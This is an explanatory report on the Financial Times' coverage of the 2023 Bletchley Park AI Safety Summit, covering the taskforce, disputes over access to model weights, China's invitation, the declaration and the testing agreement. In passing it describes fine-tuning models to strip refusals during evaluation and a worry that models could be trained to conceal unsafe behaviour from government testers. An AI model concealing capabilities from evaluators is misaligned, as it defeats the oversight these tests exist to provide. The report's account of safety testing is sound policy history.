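# How the Financial Times covered the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park

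## The announcement and the taskforce, June to September 2023

The British government hosted the AI Safety Summit, an international meeting on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking site in Buckinghamshire. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had announced it in June. It was the first global summit on AI safety, and on its opening day 28 countries and the European Union agreed the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI risks. The Financial Times (FT), a London business newspaper, is a useful guide to how the summit came about. It reported the venue eight days before the government confirmed it, and it reported that a promise Sunak had announced as settled was still being negotiated. In April it had published a long essay by the investor whom Sunak later chose to run the government's AI research team.

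George Parker's FT story of 7 June and Ian Hogarth's April essay for the paper have been reposted in full, so non-subscribers can read them. The FT's August story on the summit's date and its September report on the AI companies are available outside the paywall only in passages that other outlets quoted or summarised.

The summit grew out of events over a few weeks in spring 2023. On 24 May Sunak met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which the government regarded as the three most advanced AI developers. Their joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), listed the risks they had discussed, from disinformation and national security to "existential threats", meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. The companies discussed voluntary measures and agreed to work with a new government taskforce, but took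 on no binding duties. On 30 May dozens of AI experts signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. When the government announced the summit a week later, it cited and paraphrased their warning that AI might endanger humanity in ways similar to pandemics or nuclear weapons.

The UK government called its subject "frontier AI". *AI Safety Summit* (2023), its introduction for participants and the public, defined this as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform many kinds of task and that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The definition has no fixed threshold, so the frontier moves whenever a better model appears. Officials singled out two dangers: misuse, such as using an AI system to help with a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control over advanced systems whose behaviour departs from human values and intentions.

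### The FT's story of 7 June

George Parker's *Britain to host first global AI regulation summit in autumn* (2023) came out the day before Sunak met President Joe Biden at the White House. Parker, the FT's political editor, described the event in his first sentence as a summit on "the regulation of artificial intelligence". The UK government's announcement of the same day, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, was about a summit on "AI safety" and did not contain the word "regulation".

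A summit on regulation might be expected to end with states agreeing on rules that companies must obey. The government used "safety" to include research, testing and a shared assessment of risks, all of which companies can take part in voluntarily. None of the five objectives that ministers published for the summit in September mentioned regulation. The closest was a process for international collaboration that would support "national and international frameworks".

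The FT was only partly responsible for the difference. Inquirer Technology's *Britain to host first global summit on artificial intelligence safety* (2023) followed the government's wording. But on 12 June, according to Alliance News' *Rishi Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home' of AI regulation* (2023), Sunak was preparing to tell technology leaders that he wanted Britain to be the home of AI regulation, and perhaps of a global regulator. Downing Street seems to have used both "safety" and "regulation" that month, before it had decided what the summit was for, and Parker chose "regulation", the more ambitious term.

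Parker also described rival efforts to shape AI regulation. The G7 group of rich democracies had started its own "Hiroshima AI framework" to co-ordinate regulation, and the EU and the US were holding separate talks. Sunak "bristled", Parker wrote, when someone asked whether a midsize country could hope to lead such a debate. "That midsize country happens to be a global leader in AI," he replied, adding that few western countries other than the US had more expertise. According to the government, Britain ranked third in the world, behind the US and China, and its AI sector employed 50,000 people. Downing Street spoke of inviting "like-minded countries", and Parker noted that China would probably not be among them.

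Fewer than half of the story's twenty paragraphs are about AI. The rest cover the Washington visit: supply chains for critical minerals, long-term arms for Ukraine, Sunak's hope that British suppliers might benefit from the $369bn of American green subsidies, a round table with the heads of Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase, and the Barbour jacket Sunak was bringing for Biden. The AI paragraphs also include business news. Parker counted it as a boost for Sunak that Palantir, an American data company, had chosen Britain as its European base for AI development.

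Parker's story presented the summit as statecraft. Readers could see why the prime minister of a Britain outside the EU might want it and how crowded the field already was, but they would have learned little about what the delegates were to discuss. Parker wrote of mitigating "risk" without naming one, and he did not mention the extinction statement, frontier systems or the taskforce. He quoted only Sunak and Sunak's spokesperson. The government's announcement did quote five outsiders, but all were company executives, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

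### The taskforce and its chair

Parker's story did not mention the taskforce, which was the government's main practical investment in the subject. Ministers had committed an initial £100 million to it in April, under the name Foundation Model Taskforce. A foundation model is a general-purpose system, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that its developer trains on a very large body of data and others can adapt to many tasks. On 18 June, the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* announced that Hogarth would be chair, reporting directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. Ministers modelled the body on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had secured Britain's Covid-19 vaccines under an outside chair with wide freedom to act. The new taskforce's freedom was limited because it sat inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology,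 whose top civil servant answered for its spending, and the usual Treasury controls applied.

Hogarth had founded the concert-listings company Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural, and he co-authored an annual survey, the State of AI report. But FT readers knew him for his article *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (2023). The paper had published it by 14 April, when Longreads recommended it in *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023). Hogarth used "God-like AI" to mean a superintelligent system that learns and develops on its own and can transform the world around it. He wrote that no such system existed yet, but that a handful of companies were racing to build one without any oversight and without knowing how to do it safely. Such a system, he wrote, could bring about "the obsolescence or destruction of the human race".

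He said the computing power used for the largest models had grown a hundred-million-fold in ten years. Yet in 2021 the leading laboratories employed fewer than 100 people on alignment, the research that tries to give AI systems goals in keeping with human values. They made up 2 per cent of the staff at DeepMind and about 7 per cent at OpenAI. As a remedy, he described a thought experiment called "the Island", in which researchers could pursue God-like AI only inside one highly secure facility, cut off from outside networks, and every other attempt would be illegal. Nothing could leave for commercial use until its makers had proved it safe. He cited Cern, the intergovernmental particle physics laboratory near Geneva, as a precedent for taking profit out of risky research. He also wanted governments to control access to the most advanced chips and to question AI executives under oath.

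Two months later he was working for a government, with a budget and a research team but none of those powers. Ministers did not mention the essay when they appointed him, and there is no evidence that it won him the post, but FT readers would almost certainly have seen the appointment in light of it. Hogarth had also disclosed in the essay that he owned a small stake in Anthropic, which posed a difficulty for his new role. In September he told peers, at the first hearing of the Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023) inquiry, that he had gone through every investment with the department's top civil servant and was selling those that conflicted with the role. The job was unpaid, and he saw "some definite lunacy" in giving up valuable shares to do it.

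On 7 September the body became the Frontier AI Taskforce. In a written statement, the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), ministers said the new name acknowledged its role in evaluating risks to public safety and global security. The emphasis had changed too. In June the government had described a taskforce that would help "build and adopt" safe AI, and in May it had talked of better public services. Baroness Harding, a Conservative peer, asked Hogarth whether he had dropped the opportunities in favour of the risks. He said it was a matter of sequence, with national security first because being late there would have the worst consequences.

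The taskforce made quick progress by its own measure, the combined experience of its researchers. When Hogarth arrived in June, the department employed one frontier AI researcher, who had three years' experience. In its first progress report, on 7 September, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) put the total at 50 years. Hogarth told the peers that this meant ten people, and that private employers were offering such recruits ten times the pay. By 30 October, in a second report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) counted 150 years and 11 partner organisations. It had also helped to set up Isambard-AI, a supercomputer planned for Bristol. Years of experience are a fair measure of recruitment, which was the hard part, but they don't show whether the team had yet tested a model. The team was to present its first results at the summit, in ten-minute demonstrations.

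The peers had reservations. Harding pointed out that the advisory board, which included the pioneering AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the head of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning, was "a little annoyed" to hear that the government lacked expertise, because he had advised it for seven years. He compared the £100 million, which he said would last five years, with a public research budget of about £7 billion a year.

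### What the companies had promised

The taskforce could evaluate frontier models only if their owners gave it access. Opening London Tech Week in June, Sunak announced that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had committed to give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. The phrase was vague, since "early" suggests access before release but "priority" could mean little more than being first in the queue. Tech Monitor, a trade publication, asked all three companies how the arrangement would work, but only Anthropic replied, without giving details. In the same week, the research organisation GovAI observed in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* that nobody had yet put the pledge into operation, and doubted that early access would be enough by itself.

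By September the taskforce was describing the companies' promise more generously, with Hogarth writing in its first progress report that they had "already committed to giving us deep model access". Three weeks later the FT reported that the two sides were still negotiating how deep that access would go. According to Bloomberg Law's *UK Seeks Greater Access to AI Companies' Technology* (2023), a summary from 29 September, the FT cited several unnamed people familiar with the talks. Officials wanted to examine the models' internal workings, but the companies were reluctant because disclosure might reveal trade secrets or expose them to cyberattack. No law obliged them to agree.

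The dispute was about the difference between using a model and having a copy of it. A large language model consists mostly of its weights, a very long list of numbers set during training. Neowin's *UK government wants firms to explain the inner workings of their AIs* described them as the strengths of the connections between the model's artificial neurons. A company can keep the weights on its own machines and let outsiders query the model through an API, an interface for sending text and receiving replies. Testers can learn a lot this way, for example by asking for help with a cyberattack in a thousand different ways and recording every answer. But when the model refuses, they cannot easily tell whether it is incapable of helping or has only been trained to refuse.

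Testers who have a model's weights can train it a little further, which is known as fine-tuning, until it stops refusing requests and shows what it can do. They can also study the internal activity that leads to an answer. Hogarth told the peers that judging a model's cyber risk took expertise in fine-tuning and in extending what a model can do. But anyone who copies the weights has the whole product and can run it without the company's safeguards. Intermediate arrangements exist, such as letting testers fine-tune a model that stays on the company's servers.

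Information Age's *UK government calls for AI infrastructure access ahead of global summit* contains the longest quotations from the FT's report. An Anthropic spokesperson told the FT that handing over weights would have "significant security implications", and that the company was instead exploring whether API access could work for both it and the government. A person close to the talks defended the companies, saying "There is no button these companies can just press to make it happen."

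Others had noticed in June that the promise was vague. The FT added the substance of the disagreement, and that part of its report is solid because Anthropic replied on the record, though the other sources were anonymous. The taskforce later supported the FT's account when it wrote in its second progress report, two days before the summit, that it had been working with the companies since June "to secure" the access they had promised. The summit ended with a voluntary testing agreement, and the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, but the legal position the FT described has lasted. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, found that the government body still depended on companies' voluntary co-operation, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

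### The date and the guests

In mid-August, the FT had reported that the summit would take place at Bletchley Park at the start of November, with "like-minded" countries, leading academics and executives from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic on the guest list. *UK To Host AI Safety Summit at Start of November*, a post on the technology discussion site Slashdot, reproduces the opening of the story. The FT now described the summit as one on "the safety of artificial intelligence", but noted that Sunak had first announced one on regulation. The paper expected the agenda to cover worldwide threats to democracy, among them military uses of AI and its role in cyber security. The scope that officials later published does not include warfare.

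On the record, a government spokesperson said only that the summit would happen in the autumn. The next day, *Bletchley Park to host UK's AI safety summit in November* (2023), in the trade publication UKTN, still attributed the venue to reports. The UK government's *Iconic Bletchley Park to host UK AI Safety Summit in early November* confirmed the venue on 24 August, gave the exact dates, and named Sunak's two representatives, Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black, who were to negotiate with other countries. The names of those attending would follow "in due course".

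## Whether to invite China

China was the most disputed invitee. In June, the FT's George Parker wrote that the summit was for "like-minded countries", probably not including China. But when the summit opened, a Chinese vice-minister spoke from the same stage as the US commerce secretary.

Pressure to invite China grew over the summer. In August Darren Jones, the Labour MP who chaired the Commons business and trade committee, argued that China "ought to be" there, according to UKTN's *China should be at UK's AI summit, says Labour's Darren Jones* (2023). He accepted that tension between China and the US would keep military uses of AI off the agenda. At the end of the month James Cleverly became the first foreign secretary in five years to visit China.

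In September, it emerged that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher in March on suspicion of spying for Beijing. The researcher insisted he was innocent, and Chinese officials called the affair a fabrication. In an editorial on 17 September, the state-owned China Daily mocked Rishi Sunak's government for "flip-flopping" over the invitation under pressure from his party and from Washington.

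Cleverly confirmed the invitation two days later. When reporters asked whether China now counted as like-minded, Sunak's spokesman avoided the question, replying that China was "an authoritarian country" and that Britain should engage with it only when that served the British public (Hughes, 2023, *China invited to Sunak's AI summit despite Westminster spy row*, the Independent).

The Financial Times reported the change of course from New York, on or soon after 22 September, when Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, addressed the UN General Assembly. Dowden and Cleverly both defended inviting China when they spoke to the paper. "I don't think we can have meaningful multilateralism without engaging with China," Dowden said. He said he was "totally clear" about the security implications but still "working through" what part China would play. The government had decided to invite China without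 yet deciding which meetings it could attend.

### The case for and against

On 26 October, a week before the summit, Dowden told the BBC that China had accepted. LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden* (2023) quotes him as adding that ministers would "wait and see who actually turns up". The same day, Liz Truss published a letter asking Sunak, her successor, to withdraw the invitation.

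City AM's *'No reasonable person' can expect China to play by AI rules* quotes the letter at length. Truss wrote that Beijing saw AI as "a means of state control and a tool for national security", and that it had used technology to oppress millions. She added that "no reasonable person expects China to abide by anything agreed" at such a summit, given its attitude to international law. She also cited Dowden's own order, as digital secretary in 2020, to remove equipment made by Huawei, a Chinese company, from Britain's 5G networks. She thought the same reasoning should have governed the guest list.

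Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, had told the Daily Mail that China was not part of the "free world" and that "engaging with them only makes us look weak", according to HuffPost UK. The spying allegation strengthened this objection, and it was not the only accusation against China. Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) noted that Britain and its allies had blamed Chinese state-backed hackers for the 2021 attack on Microsoft Exchange, an email system that organisations use worldwide.

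Sunak answered his critics in a speech on 26 October, saying there could be "no serious strategy for AI without at least trying to engage" every leading AI power. Forrest and Devlin (2023) reported in *Liz Truss 'deeply disturbed' by Sunak's invitation to China* that Conservative critics of Beijing were split over the invitation. Bob Seely, an MP who wanted a tougher line on China, called it "broadly good news". He accepted that China might "see what everyone is up to, and then do their own thing", but did not want to shut it out before the conversation had begun.

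Months earlier, *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, by the GovAI researchers Garfinkel and Heim, had reported a fuller argument from a private workshop of experts. Several participants thought the summit might be the only chance to bring China in, since the G7 and the OECD, a club of mostly rich democracies, would exclude it by default. If China did not adopt safety policies of its own, its models could endanger everyone else, and export controls on chips would probably only delay it. China was also more likely to accept rules it had helped to write, and its own AI policy would soon become harder to change. One participant disagreed, saying that China's presence could make the summit less productive. Garfinkel and Heim added that some guests might lose enthusiasm and that some subjects would be hard to discuss freely with Chinese officials in the room.

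Truss's objection would have been strongest against a treaty in which other countries made concessions in return for Chinese promises, but the summit was not going to produce one. A country would gain little by breaking a statement of shared concern, so the risk of bad faith was smaller than she suggested, though the potential benefit of an agreement was also smaller. The worry about candour was more practical, and Garfinkel and Heim had pointed to the remedy of holding some meetings without China. By September, according to the state-run Global Times, the Guardian was reporting that Sunak might exclude Chinese officials from half the summit.

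Beijing also had reasons to hesitate. On 17 October the United States tightened controls on the sale of advanced AI chips to China. The next day President Xi Jinping launched a Global AI Governance Initiative, in which he called for co-operation and opposed "unilateral coercive measures". Chatham House said on 30 October that China might withdraw at the last minute.

### The scientists' statement

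As the summit opened, the FT reported in an exclusive by Yuan Yang and Anna Gross that several of the Chinese academics attending had signed a statement with Western scientists warning of an "existential risk to humanity" from advanced AI in the coming decades. One of these academics was Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University in Beijing, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

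A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, preserves the main passages under the title *Chinese scientists acknowledge xrisk & call for international regulatory body*. According to Yang and Gross, the group made these demands:

- an international regulatory body
- mandatory registration and auditing of advanced AI systems
- instant "shutdown" procedures
- 30 per cent of developers' research budgets for AI safety

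Yang and Gross found the proposals more focused on existential risk than President Biden's executive order of that week, which also dealt with algorithmic discrimination and the labour market, or the EU's proposed AI Act, which concentrated on rights such as privacy. Meyer (2023) relayed their story in Fortune, in *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer, but it's a solid start*, but described the proposals as a call for "stricter measures" than Biden's. That is a different claim, since a law can impose strict privacy duties without addressing extinction.

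The statement came out of an October meeting at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford. Yao convened the meeting with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a Tsinghua professor and former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), a release dated 31 October, contains the statement's full text in English and Chinese. Four of the 19 signatories are listed with posts at Chinese institutions. One of the others was Fynn Heide, a GovAI researcher who had argued at the summer workshop that the summit could influence China for the better.

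The FT's summary differs from the original in places. Yang and Gross wrote that AI "will pose" an existential risk, whereas the English text has "may pose". But the Chinese text uses 将 ("will") and has no word for "may", so the firmer wording has a basis in what the scientists signed. The original set a minimum of one third for safety spending, which the FT rounded down to 30 per cent.

The difference over the regulator matters more, because FT readers might have thought that prominent Chinese scientists wanted a world regulator with authority over Chinese companies. But in both languages the scientists asked for an international "coordination process", which could be as loose as a series of meetings. They placed registration and audits under domestic regulation, for each government to enforce.

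Their domestic proposals were nonetheless demanding. Registration would cover every model above a certain level of capability, including copies and derivatives of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Governments would define "red lines", and a system that crossed one would have to be shut down at once, along with all its copies. Developers would have to convince regulators, both during training and before release, that their most advanced models would not cross these lines.

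None of this was Chinese government policy. Meyer wrote that it was not "the official Chinese line just yet", though it might show where that line was going. In *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, Henshall (2023) asked a similar question about a separate paper, dated 26 October, that Yao had co-authored. Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told him that the Chinese authorities do not usually welcome petitions, and that he would not have been surprised if the academics had cleared theirs with officials. But Drexel also thought Beijing might use safety talks to buy time for its own AI development. These were informed guesses, and the Chinese delegate's remarks at Bletchley are better evidence of the official position.

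### China at Bletchley Park

Wu Zhaohui, the vice-minister of science and technology, led a delegation that was to include the foreign ministry, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the technology companies Alibaba and Tencent, according to Reuters. Reuters' *China, US and EU agree to work together on artificial intelligence safety* (2023) reported that he told the opening session that China was ready to help build an international "governance framework". He also said that all nations had the right to develop and use AI, which Drexel took as a reference to the American chip controls.

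Wu wanted AI technologies to be available to the public "on open source terms". This conflicted with the scientists' request that governments register powerful open-source models and be able to shut down every copy, which is very hard once strangers have downloaded them. Wu presented openness as a matter of fairness between countries, and it also suited China, which the United States was trying to cut off from advanced chips.

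China then joined the Bletchley Declaration. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, told the FT that China's presence was "monumental", according to the Chartered Institute of Export & International Trade. The FT's report seems to have given China similar prominence, since OODA Loop's *US, China and 26 other nations agree to co-operate over AI development* (2023) appears to reproduce the FT's headline and opening.

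Accounts of the second day conflict. Forrest and Devlin had written beforehand that Chinese officials would not be invited that day. Wu did not appear in the official handshakes or the group photograph, and when a journalist asked Sunak why China had been excluded, he did not answer directly. On 3 November, however, the Chinese science ministry told Reuters that Wu had attended a ministerial meeting on the second day (*China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting*, 2023). The British government declined to comment. Connor Horsfall wrote in the South China Morning Post that Chinese officials attended on both days but were not invited to a public meeting on AI's safety and security risks (*For global AI regulation to succeed, China must have a seat*).

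These accounts are mostly compatible, because the government had planned two sets of meetings for that day. Sunak was to convene a small group of governments, companies and experts, while Donelan led talks among ministers. Wu could have attended Donelan's talks but not Sunak's. The Chinese ministry claimed only that he attended a ministerial meeting, although the Reuters headline uses the word "leaders". This explanation is an inference, since neither government published a list of who attended which meeting.

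It is clearer what China did not join. The testing agreement reached that day covered ten countries and the EU, and the law firm Pinsent Masons did not list China among them. The Chinese ministry would not tell Reuters why. Dowden had said on the first day that it "might not be appropriate for China to join" some sessions in which like-minded countries were working together. The phrase from June was therefore still in use, as the criterion for admission to some sessions.

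Some critics had opposed inviting China, and others had predicted that it would never agree to anything. "Both were wrong," Sunak said. China's signature proved the second group wrong but not the first, who had said that China would sign and then do as it liked.

### After the summit

The scientists kept meeting, and in March 2024 a group of them agreed in Beijing on red lines that included using AI to make bioweapons or launch cyber attacks, according to a statement seen by the Financial Times (*Chinese and western scientists identify 'red lines' on AI risks*). Chinese officials began to use similar language. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, Premier Li Qiang and Foreign Minister Wang Yi had both called by October 2024 for measures to prevent humans losing control of AI, and China's leaders repeatedly praised Bletchley.

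In February 2025 Yao and other well-connected experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which they described as China's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which draws on dozens of interviews to trace the association's origins, provides the best evidence that the invitation did some good. It concludes that the presence of senior Chinese figures at Bletchley and in similar forums helped make AI safety a legitimate policy concern in China, though one that ranked below economic growth.

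The same research also partly supports Truss's side. The association is a network of existing institutions whose main job is to represent China abroad, and it did not appear to be set up to test frontier models itself, though some of its members run evaluations. Singer and colleagues thought the government backed it mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions. By mid-2025 that had not led to rigorous safety testing of Chinese models as a matter of policy, but China had not broken a promise, since it had made no binding commitment.

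On 16 July 2026 China and 28 other countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in the city. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) named Russia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Laos and Indonesia among the founding members. The organisation's aims include the safe and fair development of AI, according to Human Resources Online's *29 countries sign agreement in Shanghai to establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Participants in the GovAI workshop had hoped that including China early would lead it to help write shared rules. China attended the summit, and less than three years later it was hosting its own organisation. It has also kept talking to Britain. MLex (2026) reported that officials from the two countries met in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to deepen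 their co-operation on AI governance.

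## The summit's results: the declaration, the safety institutes and model testing

The British government came out of the summit with a permanent institute for testing AI models, a declaration on the risks of AI, and a plan under which companies would let governments test new models. None of these was legally binding, so their value depended on what governments and companies did next. The institute later won the industry's respect as a tester, but it still needs a company's agreement to examine an unreleased model.

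### The British institute

In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) announced the institute at the Royal Society in London on 26 October, six days before the summit. He said that only the companies building AI were testing its safety, and that they had an incentive to move fast and should not be "marking their own homework". He also said that only governments could properly assess the risks to national security. He refused to "rush to regulate", asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand, and the institute was meant to give the state that understanding first.

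Sunak gave the AI Safety Institute a broad remit, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks, and promised to share its work with the world. At the summit the government turned the Frontier AI Taskforce into the institute. Its mission, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*, was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. Officials said it would not certify any system as "safe" or take responsibility for a decision to release one, and that its tests might miss some of what a model could do.

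Sunak also said that the companies had "already trusted the UK with privileged access to their models". Four weeks earlier, the FT had reported that the government and the companies were still arguing about what that access meant, and later reporting supports the FT's account. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), officials had asked for the models' weights, which the companies would not consider handing over. The officials dropped the request once they realised they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface, and privately admitted that asking had been a mistake.

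A company that hosts a model on its own computers can watch the government's tests, and some researchers feared that it might then train the model to hide unsafe behaviour. According to TIME, the companies agreed as a compromise not to log the institute's tests or require individual testers to identify themselves.

### The American institute and the "upstaging" dispute

The US commerce secretary announced an American AI Safety Institute on the summit's opening day (Raimondo, 2023, *Remarks by Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo at the AI Safety Summit 2023*). Two days earlier, on 30 October, President Biden had signed an executive order on AI that involved more than 25 government agencies. It required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the federal government. Nobody took on a legal duty of this kind at Bletchley. Vice-President Kamala Harris then gave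 a speech on American AI policy at the US embassy in London. She spoke away from the summit to get the speech more press attention, according to Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023).

The FT reported suspicions that the US had timed the announcement of its own safety institute to overshadow the British summit, according to a summary in CogX's newsletter *AI Safety Summit Special* (2023). Anand Menon, director of the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, told Bloomberg that the US "definitely cut across the summit" and called the timing "insensitive". A British official replied that Washington had told London about the institute months before, and that the announcement was meant to coincide with the summit. Sunak called the American institute "a very welcome development".

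The denial addresses only part of the complaint, since London could have known of the plan for months and still lost attention to the American institute. If the official was right, Downing Street knew an American institute would follow within days when Sunak promised the "world's first" on 26 October. That may be why he did not save his announcement for the summit. Meyer (2023), in *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer*, doubted that anyone had lost, because the two institutes were going to work together.

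*Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, Gill's comment piece for the Institute for Government, cites an FT item of 3 November headed "America is a friend, it's not trying to 'upstage' the UK". The heading reads like that of a letter or opinion piece, though it could also be a quotation from an interview. Gill's footnote gives only the title and date, which aren't enough to tell, so the item is poor evidence of what the FT's own reporters had concluded.

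An FT column reposted by Today in the Markets was clearer about where power lay. The columnist, who founded the start-up news site Sifted, noted that Google, Meta and Microsoft were together worth $5tn, more than double the value of Britain's 100 largest listed companies. The columnist predicted that Biden's order would prove "far more consequential than the worthy but toothless Bletchley Declaration", but warned that the administration would struggle to turn the order into legislation. The order did have more force than the declaration, but Donald Trump revoked it less than 15 months after it was issued, on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office.

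### The Bletchley Declaration

The FT's headline on 1 November, as OODA Loop appears to reproduce it, was "US, China and 26 other nations agree to co-operate over AI development". The agreement was narrower than that. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the countries resolved to co-operate on understanding and managing the risks of AI, but did not agree to develop it together or to slow its development.

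Most of the declaration sets out what the signatories recognised. They accepted that frontier models carry the two dangers British officials had singled out, misuse and loss of control. They agreed that the models' capabilities are poorly understood and therefore hard to predict, and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The strongest passage refers to "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration does not use the words "extinction" or "existential", although Sunak had quoted the experts' warning about extinction in his speech the week before.

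The undertakings are brief:

- to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks
- to develop policies on them in each country, which could differ according to national circumstances and law
- to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety
- to meet again in 2024

The countries said companies had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encouraged them to be open about how they would measure and limit dangerous capabilities. The declaration contains no deadlines, budgets or penalties. It ends with a list of the countries "represented" rather than signatures, though almost every news report called those countries signatories. Meyer thought the lack of firm commitments was to be expected in a first attempt at compromise among rivals.

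The FT's opening paragraphs, as reproduced by OODA Loop, described the declaration as the first global statement on "the need to regulate" AI's development. This overstates the declaration, which uses the word "regulation" only once, in a list of matters to address that also includes fairness, ethics and privacy. Elsewhere the countries recognised the importance of a "pro-innovation and proportionate" governance and regulatory approach. A government could agree to all of this without passing a law, and Britain's AI minister, Jonathan Berry, said that the UK government would not legislate on AI in the next session of Parliament. The FT cautioned that delegates would probably disagree about how far controls should go.

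Reports of the number of signatories vary because the published list has 29 entries, one of which is the European Union. The Irish Times' *Global AI safety summit publishes Bletchley Declaration* (2023), a Reuters story, counted 28 countries, as the FT did. Bird & Bird's *Global superpowers sign agreement on AI safety at Bletchley Park* counted 29 "governments", and Silicon Republic's *Bletchley Declaration* (2023) had 29 "regions" in its headline. New Zealand joined later, in October 2024.

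The clearest practical product of this co-operation was a scientific report. Sunak had proposed a global panel of experts, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and nominated by the participating countries and organisations. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records that all the countries present welcomed the report. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair the writing group, with an advisory panel drawn from those countries, and the group published the report's first full edition in January 2025.

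Political agreement was harder to sustain. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 27 nations agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks, such as a model's ability to help build biological or chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. But in Paris in February 2025, the US and Britain refused to sign the closing declaration. The Journal's *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on 'ethical' AI* reported 61 signatories, including China. A British spokesperson cited the "national interest".

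### The testing agreement

On the summit's second day, a smaller group of governments and companies agreed on a testing plan. A licensed republication of an FT article, The Irish Times' *AI will render all jobs obsolete, Elon Musk tells AI safety summit* (2023), describes it as a "landmark" voluntary agreement. The agreement would allow governments, including those of Britain, the US and Singapore, to test companies' latest models for social and national security risks. The word "voluntary" helped readers, since UKTN (2023) considers it unclear whether the arrangement was binding. Information Age's *Bletchley Park AI summit takeaways* also calls it legally non-binding.

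The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the official statement, names these participants:

- **Governments:** Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.
- **Companies:** Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI.

China, which had joined the declaration the day before, is not on the list. Ireland is not on it either, although the republished FT article includes the sentence "Ireland was a signatory to the accord." Most likely, an editor in Dublin added the line for local readers and confused this agreement with the declaration, which Ireland had joined on 1 November. Ireland belongs to the EU, which took part in the testing talks, but that did not make Ireland itself a signatory.

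The official statement is weaker than the word "agreement" suggests. It is the chair's account of a meeting, in which participants "recognised" the importance of working together and governments would "plan" to invest in testing "depending on their circumstances". Each government saw its role as making sure that outsiders evaluated models "developed within their countries". Since American companies built most frontier models, this gave the US government the main role and left Britain to rely on goodwill. The statement does not oblige any company to give the British institute a model before release.

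Other official accounts described the promise in firmer terms. In the chair's summary, the UK government wrote that companies had agreed to support independent testing of their next models, and it welcomed commitments to let the institute test models before release. In the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), Sunak spoke of a "historic agreement" to test models "before and after they are released". Gill understood this to mean that developers would submit their models, and thought the summit's overall results were close to the best anyone could have expected two weeks earlier.

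According to the chair's summary, several delegates said that governments would eventually have to put voluntary commitments into law. Others suggested that developers should have to prove some models safe before releasing them, or that governments should begin testing while a model was still in training. Sunak responded to calls for binding rules by saying that legislation "takes time". The same day, the Labour Party promised that in government it would require companies to submit new models for independent tests before release.

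### Testing in practice

In February 2024, the FT reported that companies were pressing the institute to explain and speed up its tests. They wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a fault, according to *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'* (Gale, 2024) in China Daily. The government told the FT that where it found risks, "we would expect them to take any relevant action ahead of launching", according to MSPoweruser's *Tech giants like Microsoft, OpenAI want clearer rules for AI models*. However, the institute could not order a company to delay a launch.

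In April the British and American governments agreed to test models jointly and to share research and staff. They also agreed to share access to models, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, told the FT that the next generation of models "could be complete game-changers" (FT report reposted by Gamecytus, 2024).

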